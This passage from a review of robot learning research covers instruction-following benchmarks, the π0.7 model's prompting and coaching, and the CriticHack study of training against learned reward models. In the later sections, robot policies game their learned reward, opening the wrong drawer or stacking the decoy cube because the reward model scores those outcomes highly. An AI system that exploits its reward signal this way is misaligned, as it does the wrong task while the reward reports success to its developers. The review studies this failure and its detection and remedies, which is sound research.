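A small test with a real robot agreed with the simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials on instructions from training and in 6 of 40 on new instructions about the same objects. The two sets contained different tasks, so the new ones may also have been harder. In one trial, the robot was asked for the red cube but tried to pick up the blue one.

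### Which remedies failed

To test remedies, Guo and colleagues used only the tasks about what objects are like, with 800 demonstrations. The intent scores were:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance, $\omega=1.2$ | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5 with guidance, $\omega=1.5$ | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
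| Qwen-GR00T trained also on picture questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen-GR00T was a test of whether a better vision-language model would help. Guo and colleagues had asked the vision-language model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 20 questions about the scene, such as the colour of the rightmost cube, and it got 3 right. Qwen3-VL, which Qwen-GR00T is built on, got 19 right before any robot training. The resulting robot still did much worse than π0.5. Continuing to train the model on questions about pictures, so that it wouldn't forget how to answer them, didn't help consistently. The table gives the version trained with general pictures; two other versions, which used questions about the robot's own scene, scored 0 at L3. This suggests that understanding the scene isn't enough to make a robot follow instructions, as does Jiang and colleagues'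 finding that a policy can represent the requested object internally and still reach for another one.

LangForce did no better than Qwen-GR00T at any level. Guo and colleagues suggest that LangForce strengthens the statistical link between sentences and movements without teaching what the words mean. That link was already strong in their data because each of the sixteen instructions in one scene called for a different movement, so LangForce may have had little left to correct.

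Guidance made things worse even at L0, and the formula helps explain why. On LIBERO-CF the policy without an instruction clearly favoured one task, and guidance pushed the robot away from it. Here the policy has to guess among sixteen tasks. Suppose the correct movement is $(2,\,0)$ and the policy already predicts it from the instruction, but its guess without the instruction is $(0,\,2)$. With $\omega=1.5$ the robot makes the movement $(3,\,-1)$, which goes too far to the right and also moves it backwards. At the next step the policy may guess a different task, and guidance then pushes the robot in another direction. Fang and colleagues got their larger gains with a separate vision-only policy. Guo and colleagues don't describe using one, though it would have to guess too.

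More data of the same kind helped only a little. Going from 25 to 50 demonstrations per task raised π0.5's intent score at L2 from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the score at L3 from 41.5% to 53.0%, but hardly changed it at L2 (31.6% and 32.0%).

The comparison didn't include CAST. It might help with L2, since a vision-language model could describe the same block in ways that the original instructions don't. It seems less suited to L1, because it invents instructions and movements for existing images and never moves an object. Guo and colleagues also didn't vary the layouts during training, which is the obvious way to keep an instruction from always being paired with the same movement. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a real robot arm found an object in a new position far more often after training on four layouts than on one. A fair test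 on RoboFollow would need new training layouts, because a model trained on the L1 layouts would already have seen the test layouts. Guo and colleagues also mention π0.7, whose developers report better instruction-following after training on more varied data with more detailed prompts.

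## Saying how as well as what: the prompts of π0.7

The models in RoboFollow learned from six scenes and short sentences. In April 2026 the US start-up Physical Intelligence, which had also developed π0 and π0.5, presented a vision-language-action model that learned from far more varied data and receives a much fuller description of its task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model follows instructions in new homes, even when those instructions conflict with the usual behaviour in its training data. This is the strongest case so far that broader data and fuller prompts make robots follow instructions, although the company ran all the tests itself.

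### What the prompt contains

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a vision-language model that takes in the camera images and the prompt, and a smaller network turns the result into movements. The training is behaviour cloning. In the company's earlier models, the prompt was a short text. In π0.7 it can have seven parts, shown here for a robot that has to load a sweet potato into an air fryer (the speed is invented):

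| Part | Example | How often training leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Load a sweet potato into the air fryer | No rate given |
| Next subtask | Open the air fryer with the left hand | 30% of examples that have subgoal pictures |
| Subgoal pictures | The air fryer, open, from up to three cameras | 75% |
| Speed | 6000 steps | 15% together with the next two, plus 5% separately |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | The same |
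| Mistake | False | The same |
| Control mode | Joint | Never |

The task and subtask specify what to do. The speed is the length of the whole recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Most of the robots run at 50 steps a second, so 6000 steps is two minutes. People rated the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. The control mode determines whether the policy's outputs specify the arm's joints or the position of its hand.

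Subgoal pictures show how the scene should look a few seconds later. "Open the air fryer" doesn't specify where to grip the handle, but a picture from the wrist camera can show it. In Actionable Models, a person had to arrange the scene and photograph it. In π0.7, a second network generates the pictures from the current camera images, the subtask and the labels. This network started as a general image generator with 14 billion parameters, so it had already learned from the web what many objects look like.

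### Learning from failures without repeating them

Engineers usually clone only good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also used clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of earlier policies. This data includes situations that a careful operator rarely gets into, such as a half-dropped shirt, and often shows how to recover from them. But a policy trained by cloning also copies the mistakes in its data.

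Suppose there are 100 recordings of a robot reaching for the air fryer's handle. In 70 the gripper takes hold of it, and in 30 it closes too early and slips off. Without labels, the policy learns the mixture:

$$p(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_m p(m\mid o,\ell)\,p(a\mid o,\ell,m)$$

where $a$ is the action, $o$ the observation, $\ell$ the instruction, and $m$ is true if the robot made a mistake. The policy will therefore close the gripper too early about 30% of the time. If $m$ is in the prompt, training teaches it $p(a\mid o,\ell,m)$, so it learns to close early when the prompt contains "mistake: true" and to grasp properly when it contains "mistake: false". At runtime the prompt always has "mistake: false" and a quality of 5. The speed setting is the length that only the fastest 15% of recordings of the task beat.

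How well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. If the annotators overlooked 6 of the 30 slips, 6 of the 76 recordings marked as free of mistakes would contain slips, and the robot would still slip about 8% of the time.

Doing the wrong subtask also counts as a mistake. Otherwise, a recording in which the robot was supposed to pick up a fork but took a spoon would teach the policy that "fork" can mean a spoon.

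Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained eight models from scratch, one with labels and one without on each of the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while more data could make the models without labels worse. Another comparison also covered making espresso and building boxes. Leaving out either the labels or the recordings of earlier policies lowered performance on every task, mainly in the number of successes per hour.

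### Why parts of the prompt go missing

Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so π0.7 can work with whichever parts it gets. For instance, it can run without pictures when there is no time to generate them. If the omissions are independent, about 73% of the training examples have all three labels, and 7.5% have pictures but no subtask text.

Ai and colleagues had another reason for adding pictures to only a quarter of the examples. They found that the policy learns much faster when given the current image and one from a moment later, since it only has to work out the movement between them. They presumably limited the pictures so that the policy would also have to learn to act on words.

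Leaving the labels out of some training examples also makes guidance possible, because the model learns to predict actions both with and without them. To get faster and cleaner movements on difficult manual tasks, Ai and colleagues exaggerate the effect of the labels, rather than the effect of the instruction as in counterfactual action guidance. They take the prediction with labels and add between 1.3 and 2.2 times its difference from the prediction without labels, which is an $\omega$ between 2.3 and 3.2 in the earlier notation.

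When Fang and colleagues randomly hid the instruction while fine-tuning π0.5, the robot became much worse at following it. π0.7 seems to have avoided this problem, perhaps because its training drops the subtask text only when a picture replaces it. A policy that sometimes gets neither would have to guess the task from the scene, which is how the visual shortcut starts. Nobody has tested this explanation.

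### From a sentence to a movement

When someone asks for the sweet potato in the air fryer, a separate high-level policy first chooses a subtask, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand". It bases the choice on the request, the camera images and the subtasks so far. A person can also supply the subtasks.

The image generator then makes a picture of how the scene should look when the air fryer is open. This takes 1.25 seconds on four graphics processors, during which the arm keeps moving. π0.7 combines the picture with the rest of the prompt, the current camera images and a history of up to six frames per camera, taken a second apart. It predicts the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before π0.7 predicts again. The generator makes new pictures whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. If opening the air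 fryer takes 12 seconds, the robot will use about three sets of pictures and 24 to 40 predictions.

To prepare π0.7 for this, Ai and colleagues trained it on real pictures, a quarter of them from the end of a subtask and the rest from up to four seconds ahead. They also trained it on many pictures from the generator, so that it would get used to their flaws.

The system can now go wrong in more places. If the high-level policy chooses the wrong subtask, or the image generator mistakenly shows a bagel in the gripper, π0.7 may competently perform the wrong task. But a person can check the subtask and the image before the arm has moved far.

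### Unfamiliar homes and unusual requests

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with π0.5 and its successor π0.6 in three tests of instruction-following. They present most of the results in bar charts and give few exact figures.

In the first test, the robots worked in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. The rooms were messy enough to allow many other tasks, so a robot could seldom have worked out what to do from the scene alone. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than either earlier model.

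The second test covered different ways of referring to objects on a desk. All the models could follow ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon." π0.7 did better than the others on unusual ones, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate or whatever one would use to eat soup, and better still when it was given subgoal pictures. The image generator probably helped interpret these requests, since it has to determine which object to show in the gripper.

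The third test used two counterfactual instructions. In the company's recordings of clearing tables, the robot always puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. For "reverse bussing", it had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, scoring one point for each item. The other instruction was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 made much more progress than the earlier models on both tasks, but the pictures were critical on the microwave task.

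Reverse bussing is a good test because a robot that sticks to its habit scores 0 out of 12, and one that chooses at random averages 6. The microwave task is easier to score on by accident, because four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors. A robot that went through its usual routine could earn those four without moving the plate from the microwave to the fridge, unless the raters were stricter than the written rules. Progress of 60% on this task therefore wouldn't show that the robot had followed the instruction.

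Ai and colleagues say that success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. The best-documented result is for a familiar task with a new robot. When prompted with pictures, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which there was no folding data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with those arms succeeded 80.6% of the time when steering them.

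### Which part of the recipe helps?

π0.7 differs from π0.5 in its data, its prompts and its memory of earlier images, so beating π0.5 doesn't show which change made it better at following instructions. Only the subgoal pictures have a direct test, because Ai and colleagues ran the same model with and without them on the unusual requests and the microwave task. Their experiments with the labels measured how well and how fast the robot did a known task, which is a different matter from whether it did the right one.

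The evidence for broader data is slightly more relevant. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. They then tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. The model without the varied data did much worse, although both had the same amount of data, so variety matters apart from quantity. But a robot could fail to scoop rice because it can't handle the scoop, so the result doesn't show whether the varied data improved the model's understanding of the task or its physical skill.

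### Coaching a robot through a new task

The air fryer task was one of those for which Physical Intelligence had collected no data. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when it was given only the overall request.

A person then coached π0.7, giving one command at a time: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. The model did much better with this help, and adding subgoal pictures improved it further. The same was true for emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. π0.5 and π0.6 did very badly on these tasks with the same kind of coaching.

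Coaching can also replace new demonstrations. After several coached runs, Ai and colleagues trained the high-level policy to give the commands itself. On five tasks, including using the air fryer and moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the robot then did about as well on its own as with a coach. This training taught the policy only which commands to give, since nobody had steered the arms. As in SayCan, the movements and the order of the steps have different sources, and here the coach supplied the order. The uncoached attempt suggests that π0.7 could perform most of the movements but lacked the plan.

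Coaching is weaker evidence about whether a robot follows instructions. When the robot is holding a sweet potato in front of an open air fryer, the next step is fairly obvious from the scene. A stricter test would be to tell the robot at that moment to put the sweet potato on the counter instead.

### A new skill or an old recording?

Physical Intelligence describes π0.7's use of the air fryer as a sign of compositional generalization, in which a robot combines parts of what it has learned to do something new. Whether the task was new depends on the training data. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some in DROID, an open collection of recordings of a different robot arm. It says these recordings look quite different from what π0.7 did.

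That is doubtful for the DROID recording. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company's video shows the arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Replacing the bottle with a sweet potato would make this nearly the whole task. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a test question appears in the training text and a correct answer may only be memorized.

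Ai and colleagues largely accept the premise. They acknowledge that they have too much data to determine which tasks are really new, and that the data may contain related skills under another label or as part of another task. They write that the model may well be "remixing" what it has seen, but they regard this as the essence of compositional generalization. The practical benefit for the robot's user is the same, because nobody has to collect data for each new task.

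They are right about the practical benefit, as long as the remixing is reliable. The DROID arm is also a different machine from the two-armed mobile robot in the test, so π0.7 couldn't have just replayed the recorded movements. But the reply doesn't show how far the ability extends. π0.7 may need one close example for each appliance, in which case it will fail on appliances nobody has recorded, or it may be able to combine "open a drawer" with "put a vegetable in a container", in which case it should manage most of them. Removing every air-fryer recording, retraining the model and repeating the coached test would show which is true. The experiment that left out the most varied data is a step in this direction, but it removed far too much to answer the question.

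The microwave task is the more useful example for instruction-following. In the training data, food always moved between the fridge and the microwave in the opposite direction to the one requested, so the robot had to avoid repeating the familiar routine.

### π0.7 and RoboFollow

RoboFollow's best model, π0.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark's own demonstrations, mostly failed when a layout or an instruction was new. This doesn't directly contradict π0.7's results, because Guo and colleagues didn't test π0.7. Ai and colleagues used π0.7 on real robots without fine-tuning it for a particular task. Guo and colleagues cite the different training and evaluation behind π0.7's results as a motivation for their benchmark.

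Both sets of results can therefore be true. RoboFollow's training data lets a policy treat each sentence as a label for one movement, whereas π0.7 learned from many homes in which the same words went with objects in different places. Fine-tuning π0.7 on RoboFollow's demonstrations might still lead it to treat sentences as labels, as π0.5 did. The two papers agree about π0.5, which also did poorly in the company's own counterfactual tests.

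A fair comparison would test both models as released and again after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. If π0.7 follows instructions as released but stops after fine-tuning, the narrow fine-tuning data is the cause. If it still follows them after fine-tuning, its broader training gives some protection. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the data, someone would also have to train a copy of π0.7 on the same recordings with only short text prompts, which only Physical Intelligence could do.

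The scenes should allow several tasks, as RoboFollow's do, and the experimenters should swap objects and ask for different tasks in the same scene. They would also need enough trials, about 80 per policy to reliably tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one. They should score choosing the right object separately from handling it well, because π0.7 is also better than π0.5 at handling objects, and a single progress score would mix the two.

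In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) reused part of this design to test whether a video model can predict how well a robot policy will do. They ran seven versions of π0.5 on normal and reverse bussing and matched the starting conditions of the real and generated runs. Trained raters, who didn't know which runs were real, judged separately whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. When the policies acted inside the video model, the correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.98 for normal bussing and 0.87 for reverse bussing, which was not in the video model's training data. The simulated tests were therefore less reliable when the instruction went against habit. Some of the researchers work at Physical Intelligence, so this isn't an outside check on the company either.

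No independent test of π0.7 seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026. One may soon be possible, because on 13 October Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets outsiders fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. The announcement doesn't specify whether those models include π0.7.

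## Training against a learned reward model: the wrong drawer in CriticHack

π0.7 learned by behaviour cloning, which never compares the outcome of an attempt with the instruction. Reinforcement learning can add that comparison afterwards. A cloned policy is a good starting point for it, because a robot that already opens the right drawer in one attempt out of six has successes to learn from.

The difficulty is obtaining the reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work of this kind relied either on people labelling each attempt or on rewards written by hand. One training run in the drawer experiments below takes 5,040 attempts, which would take a person 14 hours to label at ten seconds each. A reward model avoids this work by scoring a video of the attempt against the instruction, for any task that someone can describe in a sentence.

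### How RoboReward and Robometer score an attempt

RoboReward is a vision-language model that scores each finished attempt with a whole number from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement violated, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose a scale over a yes-or-no verdict after testing both in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on learned yes-or-no verdicts did much worse.

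Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create examples of failure. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure at "clean the pot on the stove". This is hindsight relabelling in reverse, since it turns a success at one task into a failure at another. They also cut videos short to get examples of partial progress. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger of their two models was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model.

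Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) predicts two numbers for every frame of a video: the progress so far, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. The correct progress is easy to define for a successful demonstration (halfway through the video, it is 0.5), but not for a failed attempt, in which the robot may get close and then drop the object. Robometer therefore also learns to pick the better of two videos for the same instruction. A demonstration ranks above a failed attempt, so nobody has to score the failure. The training collection, more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, could therefore include failures that other methods discard. On unfamiliar scenes, adding the comparisons and the failures raised the agreement between Robometer's ranking of attempts and the true ranking from 0.31 to 0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1.

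Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, a vision-language-action model from 2025, also learns from experience. According to Liang and colleagues, it trains a value function that estimates how far the robot is from its goal.

Lee and colleagues measured what a robot loses when a model replaces a person as the judge. They improved a cloned policy on two new tasks, using rewards from different sources, and ran 20 trials of each result:

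| Source of the reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloned policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was clearly useful, though a person's labels were better. Liang and colleagues then compared the two reward models on another arm, starting from π0. Success at a short task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes with Robometer's rewards, but reached only 55% with RoboReward's. They attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

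To avoid this, Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer on mismatched pairs, in which a video of one task comes with the instruction for another and the correct progress is 0. But they drew these from the whole collection, so many of the pairs probably combined very different tasks, such as a video of pouring and an instruction to fold a towel. A model can reject those without checking which object the instruction names.

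### Success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, trained a policy against these models for longer and independently measured its behavior. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it didn't, and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt was a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot did the instructed action to an object the instruction did not name. All remaining attempts counted as other failures. The simulator supplied these labels, which the reward models never received.

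The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. It had learned only this task, from 167 demonstrations, and took no instruction as input. The reward model, Robometer, received the instruction "open the middle drawer" and eight frames of each attempt. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. At the start of training against this reward, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and failed in some other way in the rest.

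Luo and colleagues trained it five times against Robometer and five times on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also ran three trainings against RoboReward. The changes, in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy, were:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer pulled out, any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
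| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

All five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The runs trained on true completion changed them by −0.4 to +4.1 points. Only the reward differed, so it must be the cause.

The last column shows that the problem also affects successful attempts, since a robot can open both drawers and still count as successful. When Luo and colleagues added three more runs per reward, attempts where the robot also opened the upper drawer made up about half of Robometer's gain in success, compared with about a quarter for true completion.

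They then tested the policies on a real arm, without further training, using a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Over 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on true completion 10.0%, and the policies trained against Robometer 24.2%. Their success rates were 10.8%, 20.0% and 17.5%, respectively. The 95% interval for the 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly certain that training against Robometer led to more of these failures, but unclear how many more.

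### Two checks that found nothing

Robometer passed two checks that someone can use to judge whether a reward model is safe to train against. It separated successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training.

The usual measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had a good AUROC of 0.850, but it fell to only 0.539 when successes were compared with just the wrong-object failures.

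Both figures can be true because wrong-object failures were rare among the failures. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, against which Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. The overall value is the weighted average:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been 0 and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

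Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts with a different instruction. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does take account of the kind of task. When it was "open the top drawer", the average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer should have fallen, but it rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer stayed at about 0.6. RoboReward made the same error. For the same instruction, it gave 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that had opened the top one. Both models evidently detect that a drawer has opened, but the word specifying which drawer has little effect on their scores.

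The rise in success needs a different explanation, because one might not expect the robot to get better at opening the right drawer when the reward is the same for both.

### Where the failures come from

Reinforcement learning that starts from a cloned policy usually limits how far the new policy may stray from the old one. A standard way to write this is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

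$\tau$ is a whole attempt, $r(\tau)$ is its score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ is the new one. The KL term measures how much the two policies differ and is 0 only when they are the same. A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes differences between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^{*}(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^{*}$. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales.

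This example uses the drawer policy's starting rates and assumes that successes and wrong-object failures both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.4. The scores are invented but close to Robometer's averages.

| Outcome | Before | Score | Factor $e^{r/0.4}$ | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.771 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 25% |
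| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.133 | 45% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.536. The shares of success and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures, in which the robot achieved little and scored low, shrinks. If the reward model had also given wrong-object failures 0.2, they would have fallen to 11% and success would have reached 36%.

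When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy changes only a little, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. The share of an outcome with average score $r_c$ is then multiplied by about

$$1+\frac{r_c-\bar r}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of all attempts, 0.33 in the example. An outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above that average. A wrong-object failure doesn't have to outscore a success, only the mass of attempts in which the robot gets nowhere.

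With enough training, small differences between the highest-scoring outcomes can also decide the result. From another starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures at 0.70 on average and successes at 0.63. With $\beta=0.02$, that difference alone would favour wrong-object failures by a factor of $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect in a restricted version of the experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that the second check would have caught.

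The formula only approximates the main experiments. Training in those experiments limited the size of each update instead of penalizing the total distance from the starting policy. It could also produce movements that the starting policy never made, whereas the formula can only reweight existing ones. For comparison, Luo and colleagues chose $\beta$ so that the formula raised the average score by as much as training did. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the formula underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures by 3 points.

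### Predictions made before training

Choosing $\beta$ from the result of training doesn't test whether the formula can predict anything, so Luo and colleagues used a second task and wrote down their predictions first. A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red.

The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the experimenters swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the other one. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so it mattered which of the two scored higher. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from one position (called second here), whichever cube was there. With a blue decoy, the cube's colour affected the score more than its position did.

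| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No rise | 18% | 0% |

Robometer gave higher scores to the second position, which held the decoy in the first row and the target in the second row. In the third row, the robot trained with both decoys and had to settle on one position for both. Robometer's low scores for the blue cube outweighed its higher scores for the second position. Training on true success removed the wrong stacks in all three cases.

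These are impressive predictions, especially as the first two rows differ only in which cube stood where. But within each of the second and third rows, the target happened to be in the same position every time, so a policy that had learned the proxy goal of taking the cube from that position would have scored just as well. The 0% in those rows therefore doesn't show that the robot had learned to look for the red cube.

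### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a third check, which needs only the starting policy. An engineer runs that policy once, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more frequent.

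On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. RoboReward's averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.95 and 0.79. Both results are warnings, as is the result for videos of the starting policy on the real arm, where Robometer's average was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts. The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it. They made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the drawer task, afterwards.

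It takes between 120 and 512 attempts, a tenth or less of a training run, and a person can label that many from video when there is no simulator to do it. It is also much more informative than the AUROC. Across the restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and that of all attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with how much those failures later increased, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

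The hard part is knowing which attempts compete with each other. Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts on the drawer task, but only with correct stacks on the stacking task. When the target was in the second position, stacks of the near-red decoy averaged 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so using the drawer task's comparison there would have raised a false alarm. They knew to compare only with correct stacks because they had swapped the cubes and studied how the policy chose. An engineer with a new task would have to do something similar.

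Someone also has to think of the wrong outcome in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally. If the policy never touches the upper drawer, there are no examples of that outcome to score. The nine correct predictions cover only two tasks, and several come from the same starting policy, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests.

### Putting the other drawers back

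Once the check gives a warning, training more gently only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also considered subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but because Robometer hardly distinguishes the two instructions, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

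Changing the pictures worked. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the state of the scene, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position, and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores these new frames. If the instruction names the middle drawer and the robot has pulled out only the upper one, the new frames show both drawers closed, so there is nothing to reward. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes stayed at about 0.6.

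Three training runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, which confirms that the improvement comes from the reset.

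A simpler rule gave no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction had moved by more than 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that, so the rule removed nearly all the reward for success. After training, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator in which a program can move objects, and a list of the objects that the instruction names. Because nobody can move a real drawer back in a recorded video, all the training took place in simulation, and the arm only ran the finished policies. The reset also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the glass is upright again in the pictures that determine the reward. Some tasks also require moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the requested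 cup. Putting the box back would produce a scene that could not exist, and it is hard to say how a reward model would score it.

If people can supply labels, a small classifier trained on them is an alternative. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator. They then used its outputs to train six policies from the second starting policy. Success rates rose by an average of 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. But like MT-Opt's detectors, this kind of classifier needs new labels for every task.

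### Better prompts and longer reasoning

Other researchers have tried to make the reward model harder to exploit. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) start from a much cruder failure than the one in CriticHack. They trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using the yes-or-no outputs of a general vision-language model as the only reward. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The reward kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task. Earlier success detectors were exploited in the same way, and anyone who measured true success would have noticed the failure at once.

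Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. It cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, most of them before the task is complete. A second vision-language model looks at the verdicts that were wrong and proposes a better wording, and the program keeps the new wording if it scores higher on

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

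Because the weight is small, false successes lower the score far more than missed ones. A wording that rejects 99% of unfinished clips but accepts only half of the finished ones scores 0.995, while one that rejects 95% and accepts every finished clip scores 0.96. A wording that rejects everything would score 1.0, just short of the perfect 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from several starting points to avoid getting stuck there. They report better policies than with other reward models of this kind, in simulation and on a real arm.

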